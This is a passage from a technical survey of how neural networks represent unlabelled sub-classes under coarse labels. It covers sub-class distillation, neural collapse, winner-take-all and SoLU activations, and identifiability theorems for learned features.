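Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, trained networks to form their own sub-classes for use in distillation. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to copy the probabilities that a large "teacher" network gives to all classes, including the wrong ones. With only two classes, these probabilities give the student little information, so they trained the teacher to divide each class into sub-classes that the student could copy too.

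Their test case, CIFAR-2x5, puts the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two. One contains airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the other contains dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The teacher has ten output units, five for each class, with one softmax over all ten. The probability of a class is the sum of its five sub-class probabilities, and the loss for a picture with label y is

L = −log Σₖ P(y, k),

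where P(y, k) is the probability of sub-class k in class y. Müller and colleagues thus replaced the maximum of 2016 with a sum, which lets every unit in the correct class learn from the label.

The units in a group learn at unequal rates. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of sub-class k is P(y, k) − P(y, k)/P(y), where P(y) is the sum of P(y, k) over the sub-classes of class y. Suppose two sub-classes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the other three have almost none, so P(y) is 0.5. The derivatives for the first two are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The leading unit therefore gets a gradient four times as large as the second unit's, and the other three get almost none. Once P(y) reaches 1, all these gradients are zero, even if the units divide the total unevenly.

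With this loss alone, a 20-layer residual network identified the ten original classes with 39.3% accuracy, under one-to-one assignment. Knowing the correct half and guessing within it would give 20%. The researchers noticed that some sub-classes "die" during training, meaning that they stop winning any pictures. To prevent this they added a second loss, which in each batch of n pictures is, up to a constant,

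(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(v̂ᵢ·v̂ⱼ / T),

where v̂ᵢ contains the ten scores for picture i, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and T is a temperature. The dot product v̂ᵢ·v̂ⱼ is largest when two pictures have the same pattern of scores. The loss therefore rises if the network treats all the pictures alike, and spreading them over different sub-classes lowers it. Accuracy on the ten classes rose to 64.6%, and the best of three runs reached 70.2%. Accuracy on the two labelled classes stayed at 94.2%.

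The improvement came with a large increase in the number of units the network used. Usage entropy is −Σ uₖ log₂ uₖ, where uₖ is the share of pictures on which unit k has the highest score. It is 3.32 bits when all ten units win equally often. It was 1.87 bits without the diversity loss and 3.19 bits with it, equivalent to about 3.7 and 9.1 equally used units. One-to-one assignment matches each unit to only one class, which is a tenth of the pictures, so a network using just four units could score at most 40%. The 39.3% may therefore be due more to unused units than to badly matched ones.

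Competition was already strong without the diversity loss, but the same few units kept winning. Müller and colleagues also measured the entropy of the ten probabilities for single pictures, which is low when one unit clearly wins. It was 0.13 bits without the diversity loss and 0.42 bits with it. GSMax has no term for balance either, and Li and colleagues didn't report how often each unit won, so unused units may have worsened their result too.

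A diversity loss assumes that the hidden kinds are about equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10 by construction. CIFAR-2x5 is also an easy case because its classes are arbitrary mixtures, and an airplane and a cat look far less alike than two kinds of fish. The 64.6% therefore doesn't show that the diversity loss would beat GSMax on CIFAR-100. Most of the remaining errors were among cats, birds and deer.

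CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, is a harder test because the attributes overlap. A person can be blond, smiling and wearing glasses at once, so exclusive units can't match the attributes one to one. The researchers trained a teacher to tell men from women, with ten sub-classes for each. Some sub-classes contained an unusually high share of blond people, but the paper gives no overall score for how well the sub-classes match the attributes.

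### Useful sub-classes without human names

The teacher's invented sub-classes helped the students. On CIFAR-2x5, a student that learned from the teacher's two class probabilities reached 90.1% accuracy, while one that learned from its ten sub-class probabilities reached 91.4%, about the same as a student trained on the true ten classes (91.3%). This similar accuracy does not establish that the teacher's sub-classes match the true classes.

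Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, give a reason for caution. They left the teacher unchanged and derived sub-classes from its penultimate layer. For each class, they found the directions along which the activations vary most, applied a random rotation to even out the variance, and split the class probability according to an image's position along the rotated directions. On a two-label version of CIFAR-100, a student trained this way reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for ordinary distillation. Using the true 100 classes instead gave 86.4%.

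There is no particular reason to expect a randomly rotated direction to match a human concept, yet the student benefited from it, so the gain from distillation is poor evidence of alignment. Loo and colleagues also point out that the diversity loss is inconvenient to tune, because every change to its strength or temperature requires retraining the teacher.

*Arbor* (2026) studies datasets where some classes have fine labels and others have none. It describes the loss that sums over sub-classes as still the standard way to train on coarse labels. Under this loss, a classifier assigns pictures of a class without fine labels to a known class in the same super-class. The cause is similar to that of the unused units, since the sum can be high without a new unit. *Arbor* adds a separate unit for the unknown class, with a gate that sets how much of the super-class's probability the unit gets. On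 photographs of cars, birds and aircraft, with 90% of the labels coarse, this method assigned 76–85% of the pictures from unknown classes to the right super-class. The method must be given the super-classes that contain an unknown class, much as GSMax must be given the number of kinds.

Other work on coarse labels has moved away from single units. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025), for example, trains a network on broad categories, then fits a classifier for the fine categories from a few labelled examples. This tests whether the fine categories can be decoded, which is possible without a prior for competition between neurons.

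### Winner-take-all layers

Competition can also occur throughout a network, in groups unrelated to the labels. A local winner-take-all layer divides its units into blocks of U. Each unit computes a weighted sum, the winner in each block passes its sum to the next layer, and the others output zero. Unlike GSMax, the layer has no state in which a whole block is silent.

Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, built such layers into image classifiers and sampled each block's winner from a softmax over its units. Their loss penalizes departures from a uniform prior, under which each of the block's U units wins with probability 1/U. For one block and one image, the penalty is log U − H, where H is the entropy of the winning probabilities. With 16 units, the penalty is 4 bits if one unit is certain to win and zero if all are equally likely to win.

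This penalty discourages confident choices. It resembles a balance loss, but it is 4 bits per picture whether one unit in a block wins every picture with certainty or 16 units each win a different sixteenth of the pictures with certainty. The loss in *Subclass Distillation*, by contrast, encouraged different choices for different pictures.

Strong competition reduced accuracy only slightly. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, reached 72.2% on ImageNet with its usual activation function. It reached 72.5% with blocks of 2 units, 71.1% with blocks of 16, and 70.5% with blocks of 24, where only about 4% of the units are active. A convolutional network trained on scenes was more sensitive, and its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 49.5% with blocks of 8.

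The evidence on meaning is weaker. Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP, a vision-language model, to find a description for each unit in the last hidden block, then measured how similar the descriptions were to the ImageNet class names. When they drew the descriptions from the 20,000 most common English words, the similarity rose from 0.613 in the ordinary network to 0.646 with blocks of 16. When they drew them from the class names themselves, it barely changed (0.585 in both). The comparison is also a poor test of the 2016 hypothesis, because a unit for "fin" would score low if its description was far from every class name, while a unit that copied a training label would score high.

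In an ordinary DeiT-Tiny, about 98% of the units in that block were active on an average picture, compared to 6% with blocks of 16. Someone trying to explain the network's answer therefore has far fewer units to examine, but this would be true even if the units matched no concept.

### Competition across a whole layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a softer kind of competition in language models. They started from the problem that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. They replaced the usual activation function with

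SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where the softmax runs over the whole layer, or over large blocks of it in the bigger models. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature on one neuron keeps its strength, and a feature spread over four loses most of it. The input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0), so two strong neurons can remain active together. That makes SoLU less hostile to parts than a group with a single winner, since a fin and a tail could both keep their neurons.

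The researchers showed human evaluators the text on which a neuron fired most strongly, without saying which model the neuron came from. The evaluators counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of those firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. Each figure is based on 60 neurons per model.

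SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, directly after SoLU. But rescaling undoes the suppression. A pattern that SoLU has shrunk evenly regains its size, and the denominator of the softmax, which is the part that makes neurons compete, cancels completely:

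LN(x · exp(x)/Σ exp(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The next layer receives the same input as it would if an exponential function were applied to each neuron separately, followed by the same normalisation. The evaluators saw the activations before normalisation, where the competition was visible. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU also achieved about half the gain, so competition can't explain all of it.

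One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated examples among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. This is only suggestive, because he knew which examples came from before normalisation and which from after. Elhage and colleagues later became more doubtful about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues from this episode for constraining the whole network, for instance by training it with most of its weights at zero, because constraining one layer leaves the pressure towards superposition in place.

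In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) used competition only during training. Small learned gates chose k units to keep active at each step, and the network learned from its predictions both with and without the other units. The researchers then removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer, and had a language model describe each neuron in words and predict its activations from the description. With k = 2, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.46, against 0.41 for a network trained without gates, so the gain persisted after the gates were removed. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.73 to 6.66. The models had only about 3 million parameters and learned from simple children's stories.

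### Specialised neurons without competition

Competition may not be necessary when the task depends on hidden groups in the data. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data from 25 well-separated clusters. The network had to predict a number by a rule that differed between clusters, and in each cluster only one direction of the input mattered. The network received no cluster labels, and its neurons were not put in groups or made to compete.

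Many neurons specialised nonetheless. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, about 16% of the active neurons had weights concentrated on a single cluster's position and relevant direction. Of these, 66% got more than half of their total squared activation from that cluster. With ReGLU, which sets negative values of one weighted sum to zero and multiplies the result by another weighted sum, the figures were 44% and 96%. When weights were randomly oriented, almost no neurons were specialised.

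The networks had to identify the cluster because the same input values had different correct answers in different clusters. With super-class labels, a network can predict the correct label without distinguishing a trout from a shark, so a prior for competition has to encourage it to separate them.

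## What coarse labels leave of the sub-classes

An ordinary network trained on super-classes may still separate trout from sharks, even though its labels don't require it. If one of its layers already encodes the difference, a prior only has to concentrate it in one unit. Rearranging the units can't recover the difference if training has removed it.

### Neural collapse

The main reason to expect removal is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after a network labels all its training pictures correctly, the last-layer representations of pictures with the same label converge towards one point. (The last layer here is the one just before the output.) Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, use the standard measure,

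NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of labels. Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around the mean for their own label, averaged over the labels, and Σ_B is the covariance of those means around the overall mean. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of division, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. NC₁ therefore compares the spread within labels to the spread between them. If two labels have means at −1 and 1 on a line, and the variance around each mean is 0.01, then NC₁ = ½ × 0.01/1 = 0.005. Under neural collapse it approaches zero.

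Theorists explain this with a model that treats each last-layer representation h as a free variable, as if the layers below could send any picture to any point. If the output layer is fixed and the loss includes a small penalty on the size of h, the loss for one picture depends only on h and the label, and it has a single lowest point. Every picture with the same label therefore has the same best h. A dolphin and a beaver, both labelled "aquatic mammal", would have the same representation, so every unit in that layer would have the same activation for both.

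Real layers can't move pictures so freely, and a small ratio is still above zero. A cluster that looks like a point from a distance may still consist of two separate groups, and a linear classifier with large weights can magnify the gap between them.

### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues looked for such halves by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on the five labels until it made no training errors, and confirmed that neural collapse had occurred. Then they measured the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes. Airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs, whereas under complete collapse the two distances would be equal. This difference appeared early in training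 and remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

To find out how much of the original labelling the layer retained, Yang and colleagues used a procedure that needs no original labels until the final scoring:

1. Within each super-class, reduce the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Split the resulting points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of two centres and adjusts the centres to fit.
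3. Train a linear classifier on the full representations to predict the ten clusters, and apply it to the test pictures.

The researchers then matched the clusters to the original classes, using the best one-to-one matching. The classifier got more than 93% of the test pictures right, about as many as the same network trained on all ten labels. Choosing the best matching can't explain this, because a random split of a pair of classes with 2,000 test pictures would score only about 51% after the same choice.

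The procedure depended on knowing that each super-class contained two sub-classes. The effect also varied with the architecture. DenseNet-121, another deep convolutional network, kept the original classes apart, but a VGG network mixed them even early in training, and the researchers did not settle why. The 93% figure measures how well the sub-classes can be decoded, not how well any single unit aligns with them.

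In a reverse experiment, each CIFAR-10 class was split at random into two labels, making 20 in all. Early in training, the representations still formed ten clusters, and traces of those clusters remained at the end. The last layer's representations evidently depend on the images as well as the labels.

### Natural and random super-classes

Like the arbitrary halves in *Subclass Distillation*, these pairs are an easier test than natural super-classes. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official super-classes of CIFAR-100, it separated only some of the sub-classes. In their t-SNE plots, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other three invertebrates in their super-class were more distinct. When they instead merged the 100 classes at random into 20 groups of five, the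 sub-classes within a group separated much better. These comparisons rest on plots, which don't measure the size of the difference.

Random merging removes the resemblance within a group and usually gives similar classes different labels. A bicycle's group has room for four of the other 99 classes, so the chance that it includes motorcycles is only 4%. In nearly every random merge, the network therefore has to tell bicycles from motorcycles to get the labels right. Cats and dogs also had different labels in the merged CIFAR-10, so the network had to tell them apart too. The 93% comes from a task whose labels indirectly supplied many of the distinctions that natural super-classes leave out.

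In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) studied when fine labels help a network with a coarse task. They call a boundary between sub-classes redundant if the coarse task doesn't need it. For example, the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant when cats and dogs form one class and cars and trucks the other, but the network needs it when cats and trucks form one class and dogs and cars the other.

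The loss shows what coarse training omits. If ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of the correct sub-class and Ŷ is the total for its super-class, the fine loss for one picture is

−log ŷᵢ = −log Ŷ + log(Ŷ/ŷᵢ).

The first term is the coarse loss, and the second penalises confusion within the super-class. For a trout picture with a probability of 0.9 for fish and 0.3 for trout, the coarse loss is 0.11 and the second term is 1.10. Coarse training would barely adjust the network in response to this picture, although the network has mostly failed to recognise the trout.

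In small networks with 30 hidden neurons, training on fine labels never improved coarse accuracy when cats, dogs, cars and trucks were grouped naturally, but consistently improved it when the grouping was mixed. Pirovano and colleagues could control redundancy exactly only on artificial data, where points lay on concentric circles with alternating coarse labels. When each circle was its own sub-class, training on fine labels was never less accurate than training on coarse ones, and its advantage shrank as the researchers mixed sub-classes across circles. They found no general way to measure redundancy in photographs. Because they measured only coarse accuracy, their experiments show which distinctions a coarse task needs, but a network may keep more than those.

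### Two theorems with different answers

Two mathematical results make the contrast more precise. Yang and colleagues proved the first, which shows that sub-classes stay separate in a simple case. The inputs form four clusters, whose means μ₁ to μ₄ have equal length and are at right angles. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. A network with one hidden layer starts from small random weights and learns by gradient descent. After a suitable number of steps, with high probability, the hidden representations of two inputs from cluster 1 are much more similar than those of one input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

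The proof follows one neuron at a time. Let ζ₁ = w · μ₁ be the neuron's response to the mean of cluster 1. While responses are small, each step changes it by approximately

Δζ₁ = ητ²ζ₁²/8,

where η is the learning rate and τ is the length of the means. The response to cluster 2 follows the same rule, and because the means are at right angles, neither response affects the other. The change is always positive. A neuron that starts with a positive ζ₁ therefore responds more and more strongly to cluster 1, while one that starts with a negative ζ₁ drifts towards zero.

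About a quarter of the neurons start positive for cluster 1 and negative for cluster 2, and these pull the two clusters apart. Another quarter start positive for both and come to respond to both. So even in this favourable case, many single neurons stay mixed, although the layer as a whole separates the sub-classes. The guarantee also covers only an early stage of training, before the outputs grow large, and not the late stage in which neural collapse occurs.

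Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, proved something close to the opposite. In their model, a picture consists of many patches. Some contain a feature common to the whole super-class, such as the scales of fish, some contain a feature of one sub-class, such as the spots of a trout, and the rest contain noise. Each picture has about as many super-class patches as sub-class patches, and all the features are at right angles to one another.

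At the start of training, every feature has a few neurons that happen to respond to it alone, and all features get a similar total response. The balance then shifts:

1. Every fish picture contains scales, but if there are k equally common kinds of fish, only one in k contains trout spots.
2. The gradient therefore strengthens the scale detectors about k times as fast as the spot detectors.
3. Once the scale detectors make the network confident of the label, the gradient nearly vanishes and all the detectors almost stop growing.
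4. The spot detectors end up about k times weaker than the scale detectors.

With five kinds of fish, a response of 10 to scales would come with a response of about 2 to spots. The theorem covers the case where the number of sub-classes grows with the input dimension, and in that limit the response to sub-class features shrinks to zero. The network then does well on ordinary test pictures but fails on a substantial share of pictures that lack the common feature. Under fine labels, scales and spots appear equally often among the pictures labelled "trout", so the detectors for both grow at a similar rate.

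The two models differ in their activation functions, losses and length of training, but they lead to opposite answers because only one gives the sub-classes a common feature. In the model of Yang and colleagues, only the two cluster means indicate the label +1, so the network has to respond to both. Hong and colleagues give each super-class a feature that determines the label by itself. Without the scales, the spots would be the only evidence that a trout is a fish, and the spot detectors would have to keep growing until the network's predictions were confident. The merged airplanes and dogs resemble the first model, while bicycles and motorcycles, which share wheels and handlebars, are closer to the second.

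An experiment with artificial clusters connects the two cases. For some super-classes, Yang and colleagues placed the two sub-class means around a shared centre, which acts as a common feature. The trained network separated two sub-classes clearly only if their means were far enough apart. The test is partly confounded, because moving the means together also makes the inputs harder to distinguish.

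Networks trained on photographs also seem to learn common features first. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained several networks on the 1,000 narrow labels of ImageNet and grouped the predictions into broad categories. Accuracy on the broad categories came near its maximum within the early epochs, while accuracy on the narrow ones was still rising. Random groups of the same sizes did not show this early rise. Malashin and colleagues suggest that neurons for shared features fire more often and so train faster, which is also the mechanism in the proof by Hong and colleagues. In ImageNet training, the narrow labels keep producing a gradient until the network has learned the less common features too, but super-class labels do not.

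Hong and colleagues tested their theory on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 11 super-classes as the target. Pretraining on finer biological labels reduced the error up to about 1,000 sub-classes, after which it rose again. Randomly assigned sub-classes did worst, so the gain came from meaningful distinctions rather than the number of labels. This benefit under a natural hierarchy contrasts with the result Pirovano and colleagues got from small networks. They also found that the advantage of fine labels depends on the number of parameters and training pictures.

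### How much survives under natural labels

Neither theorem establishes how much a network trained on coarse labels retains about the sub-classes, such as the five kinds of fish in CIFAR-100. Measurements on that dataset, all made after training on its 20 natural super-classes, vary widely.

At the low end, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls pictures with the same label together and pushes others apart. A linear classifier then trained on the representations with all 100 fine labels reached 26.11% accuracy. Identifying every super-class correctly and guessing among its sub-classes would give 20%, so little of the sub-class information was linearly decodable.

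Sub-class accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, peaking at about 80% for some sub-classes, and then fell, while super-class accuracy never dropped. Xue and colleagues proved for a linear model that the contrastive loss doesn't by itself require the network to lose the sub-classes on new pictures. Many solutions minimise the loss, and some of them keep the sub-classes apart, but the solution with the smallest weights merges them. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and they conjecture that this tendency causes the forgetting.

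At the high end, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Grafit*, trained a ResNet-50 with the ordinary classification loss. They then predicted each test picture's fine class by nearest neighbours, using a vote over the fine labels of the training pictures with the most similar representations. The predictions were correct 71.8% of the time. An earlier baseline of the same kind had reached 54.2%, and Touvron and colleagues credit much of their improvement to a better training procedure.

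The two studies used different networks, losses and classifiers, so the gap between 26% and 72% has no single explanation. The contrastive loss probably contributed because it acts directly on the distances between pictures with the same label. The nearest-neighbour method probably contributed too, because it can use small local differences. The same ResNet-50 did much worse when Touvron and colleagues ranked the whole training collection by similarity to a test picture. Its mean average precision was 42.5%, where 100% would mean that every picture of the right kind came before all the others. A trout's closest neighbours were often trout, but the trout as a whole did not form a compact group that a clustering method could easily find without labels.

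On larger datasets, too, networks trained on coarse labels retain much of the information that distinguishes sub-classes. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet on 127 broad ImageNet classes. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy on fine classes it had never seen as labels was only about 15% lower than after training on those classes directly.

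### Adding a reason to keep the differences

Both groups that measured CIFAR-100 recovered more of the sub-class structure by adding a loss that doesn't use labels. Xue and colleagues added an unsupervised contrastive loss, which treats two altered copies of one picture as a match and copies of different pictures as a mismatch. The network then has to represent a trout and a shark differently even though they share a label. Linear accuracy on the sub-classes rose from 26.11% to 41.37%. They also proved that, in the linear model, the smallest-weight solution for the combined loss keeps both the class feature and the sub-class feature, under conditions where each loss alone would drop one of them.

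Touvron and colleagues combined the coarse labels with a loss that trains the network to predict the representation of one altered copy of an image from that of another. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 71.8% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 54.7% to 69.1% on ImageNet with the 127 broad labels. Mean average precision on CIFAR-100 rose to 55.7%, so the sub-classes had also become more compact.

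Labels still matter when the additional loss is used. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 species, the method's accuracy rose as the labels got closer to the species. It identified 15.9% of the test pictures correctly when trained without labels, 20.4% when trained on the six biological kingdoms, 51.2% when trained on families, and 67.7% when trained on the species themselves.

A label-free loss can also preserve differences that are irrelevant to the sub-classes. Two pictures of trout differ in their backgrounds, and the loss rewards the network for recording that too. Xue and colleagues added an artificial pattern to CIFAR-100 pictures that made them easy to tell apart but had nothing to do with their classes. Unsupervised training with a narrow representation reached only 11.67% accuracy on the sub-classes, against 38.51% with a much wider one, because the narrow representation captured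 the added pattern at the expense of differences between sub-classes.

### From the layer to the neuron

Few of these studies looked at single units. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, did so for wide residual networks trained on the 20 super-classes, with no prior for hierarchy. For each neuron and sub-class they calculated

(μ_sub − μ_rest) / (σ_sub + σ_rest),

where μ_sub and σ_sub are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's response to the sub-class, before the activation function, and μ_rest and σ_rest are the same for the rest of its super-class. If a neuron averages 3 on trout and 1 on other fish, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, its selectivity for trout is 2.

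In one network, which labelled 82.31% of test pictures correctly, a neuron gradually learned to separate rockets from the other vehicles in their super-class, as if trained to do so. The best neuron for rays, the sub-class with the median score, separated them less clearly. Very few sub-classes scored nearly as high as rockets. Rockets look little like the lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors in their super-class, which fits the finding that dissimilar sub-classes remain the easiest to tell apart.

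Even the rocket neuron is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. The researchers picked it as the best of roughly 2,000 or more neurons. The measure compares rockets only with other pictures from the same super-class, so a neuron that also fired on skyscrapers, which are in a different super-class, would score just as well.

The location of the selective neurons is more encouraging for the hypothesis. Across 64 networks, selectivity tended to increase with depth. The overall spread within a super-class fell sharply in the last layer before the output, as neural collapse would suggest, but the relative separation of the sub-classes did not. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also found that networks with more selective neurons tended to generalise better, so pressure for accuracy doesn't always work against sub-class units.

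### Placing and preserving

The role of a prior therefore depends on the super-class. Where the sub-classes look different and share no feature that determines the label, as with airplanes and dogs, an ordinary residual network already encodes the distinction in its last layer. The prior has to align that distinction with particular axes by favoring them over all others that carry the same information. Competition within a group, as in GSMax, is one way to do this.

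The coarse loss does little to keep crabs and lobsters apart, and further training may merge them, so a prior has to preserve the difference between them before it can assign units to each. The diversity loss in *Subclass Distillation* and the label-free losses above both help with this, because they penalise a network for treating all the pictures in a super-class alike. However, they do not specify which differences to keep. A network could satisfy them by grouping the crab and lobster pictures by sand colour, and a competitive layer on top would then assign its units to sand colours.

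## Which assumptions determine what a single unit represents

A layer can separate trout from sharks without having a unit for either. The next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the units, not just a rotation like the one applied to the AlexNet layer. If h is the vector of activations in the last layer before the output and Wh is the vector of scores, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the scores and the loss unchanged, whatever the labels are. Any preference for one set of axes therefore has to come from the activation function, the penalties or the data.

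### A rotation that the labels can't detect

Suppose a layer of two units has the activations (1, 0) for a trout and (0, 1) for a shark, and the score for "fish" is h₁ + h₂, which is 1 for both. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The network can now compute the score as 1.41h₂, which is still 1 for both.

The rotation leaves the fit to the label unchanged but raises the sum of the absolute activations for each picture from 1 to about 1.41. A sparsity prior that penalises this sum therefore favours the original axes, where each fish has its own unit. A penalty on the squared activations favours neither set of axes, because the sum of the squares is 1 before and after the rotation.

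Most networks already have components that break the symmetry. ReLU can't output −0.71, so it rules out this rotation. Two non-negative vectors at right angles can't both be positive in the same unit. The only rotations or reflections that keep both fish's activations non-negative therefore leave the units unchanged or swap them. ReLU still allows mixtures that aren't rotations, such as (1, 0.5) for the trout and (0.5, 1) for the shark.

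Weight penalties discourage such mixtures if the two fish have separate labels. Suppose the layer receives one input for each fish, there are no biases, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights into and out of the layer. The penalty is then 4 for separate units and at least 6.67 for the mixture, however the network divides the scale between the incoming and outgoing weights.

If both fish have the label "fish", the penalty is still 4 for two separate units but only 2.83 for a single unit that responds to both. Weight penalties can thus help align units with labels while merging the sub-classes under each label. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' result that the smallest-weight solution of their linear model merges sub-classes.

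### Degrees of recovery

Theorists study this problem by assuming that hidden factors generated the data, then asking how closely a trained model must match those factors. The answer depends on which changes to the layer the assumptions allow.

| Changes left open | What one unit can represent |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map of the whole layer | A mixture of concepts, although a linear classifier can read each of them |
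| Any invertible map within each group of units | A mixture of the features of one concept |
| The order of the units, and an invertible function of each | One concept, on a distorted scale |
| The order and scale of the units | One concept |

The first row gives decodability, and the last two give alignment with a factor. But that factor is part of the assumed process, and people may not have a word for it.

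*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) reduces many such results to one rule. Under technical conditions, the only transformations that can remain are those allowed by both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and the assumptions about how they produce data. For example, if the data are an unknown linear mixture of the concepts, the assumptions about data production allow every invertible linear map. Both sets of assumptions then allow rotations if the concepts are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, but only reorderings if the concepts are one-hot vectors like those for the trout and the shark.

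### Pictures without labels

Unlabelled pictures can't determine the axes either without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for two or more independent factors that have a probability density, such as an object's size and position. They showed that infinitely many re-encodings make every new factor depend on every old one while leaving the distribution unchanged.

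One way to construct a second set of factors is to convert each original factor to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotate the Gaussian variables, and convert them back. The rotated variables are still independent Gaussians, so the last step restores the original distribution. A method that receives only the pictures can't determine which set of factors produced them, and if its units match one set, they are entangled with the other.

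Super-class labels don't help identify factors that are unrelated to the label. Suppose an animal's size and pose are independent of each other and of whether it is a fish. Re-encoding size and pose along different axes can leave the joint distribution of pictures and labels unchanged, so the labels provide no evidence about which axes are right.

The theorem applies only to variables that have a density, so it doesn't cover a discrete choice such as trout or shark. It also concerns arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it leaves out any structure that real generative processes may have. Suitable assumptions about that structure could still single out one set of axes.

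The assumptions built into the leading methods of the time were not enough in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets with known factors. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-aligned models without the true factors. So if a prior works only on some runs, a user without labelled sub-concepts can't tell which runs succeeded.

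### What classification recovers

With class labels, a network can recover the factors up to a linear map. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each picture comes from a point z on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and that a continuous function maps each z to a different picture. Each class c has a direction v_c, and its points form one round cloud around that direction, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A larger κ makes the cloud tighter. They also assume that the network has d units before its linear output layer and that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

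The activations h are then a linear function of z. If the classes are equally common, the argument runs as follows:

1. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of classes c and a, given the picture, is κ(v_c − v_a)·z. This is linear in z.
2. At the lowest loss, the network's probabilities are the true ones. Its own log-ratio, β(w_c − w_a)·h, must therefore have the same value, where w_c holds the output weights for class c and β is a scale.
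3. If there are at least d + 1 classes and their directions are spread out enough, these equations determine h as a linear function of z.

The theorem explains why linear classifiers can read so many unlabelled concepts from trained networks, but it predicts nothing about single filters because it does not determine the representation's axes.

In simulations with 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance of the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with 5 factors and much tighter clouds. Reizinger and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on rendered scenes labelled only by object category. A linear readout of its activations correlated at 0.99 with the object's size, compared with 0.21 for a readout of the raw pixels. In networks trained on ImageNet, linear classifiers did better than chance at predicting most of the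 human-annotated factors, though some, such as brightness, were also readable from the pixels.

The 20 super-classes of CIFAR-100 don't meet the assumptions. Twenty labels can determine at most 19 factors. The fish super-class also contains five kinds of fish, so in this model it would be five clouds instead of one. The probability of "fish" is then proportional to Σₖ exp(κ vₖ·z), summed over the kinds, whose log isn't linear in z, so step 1 fails. In nearly all their simulations, Reizinger and colleagues found that class labels gave better recovery than a separate label for every picture, and they suggested that even a coarser task may be enough. But each simulated class was a single cloud, so this result doesn't carry over to super-classes.

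### Labels that use features in different combinations

Sparsity can turn linear recovery into alignment if the network learns many tasks. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) assume that all tasks share one set of features but each task needs only a few. The network learns the features jointly and fits a separate linear predictor for each task. No predictor may use more features than its task needs.

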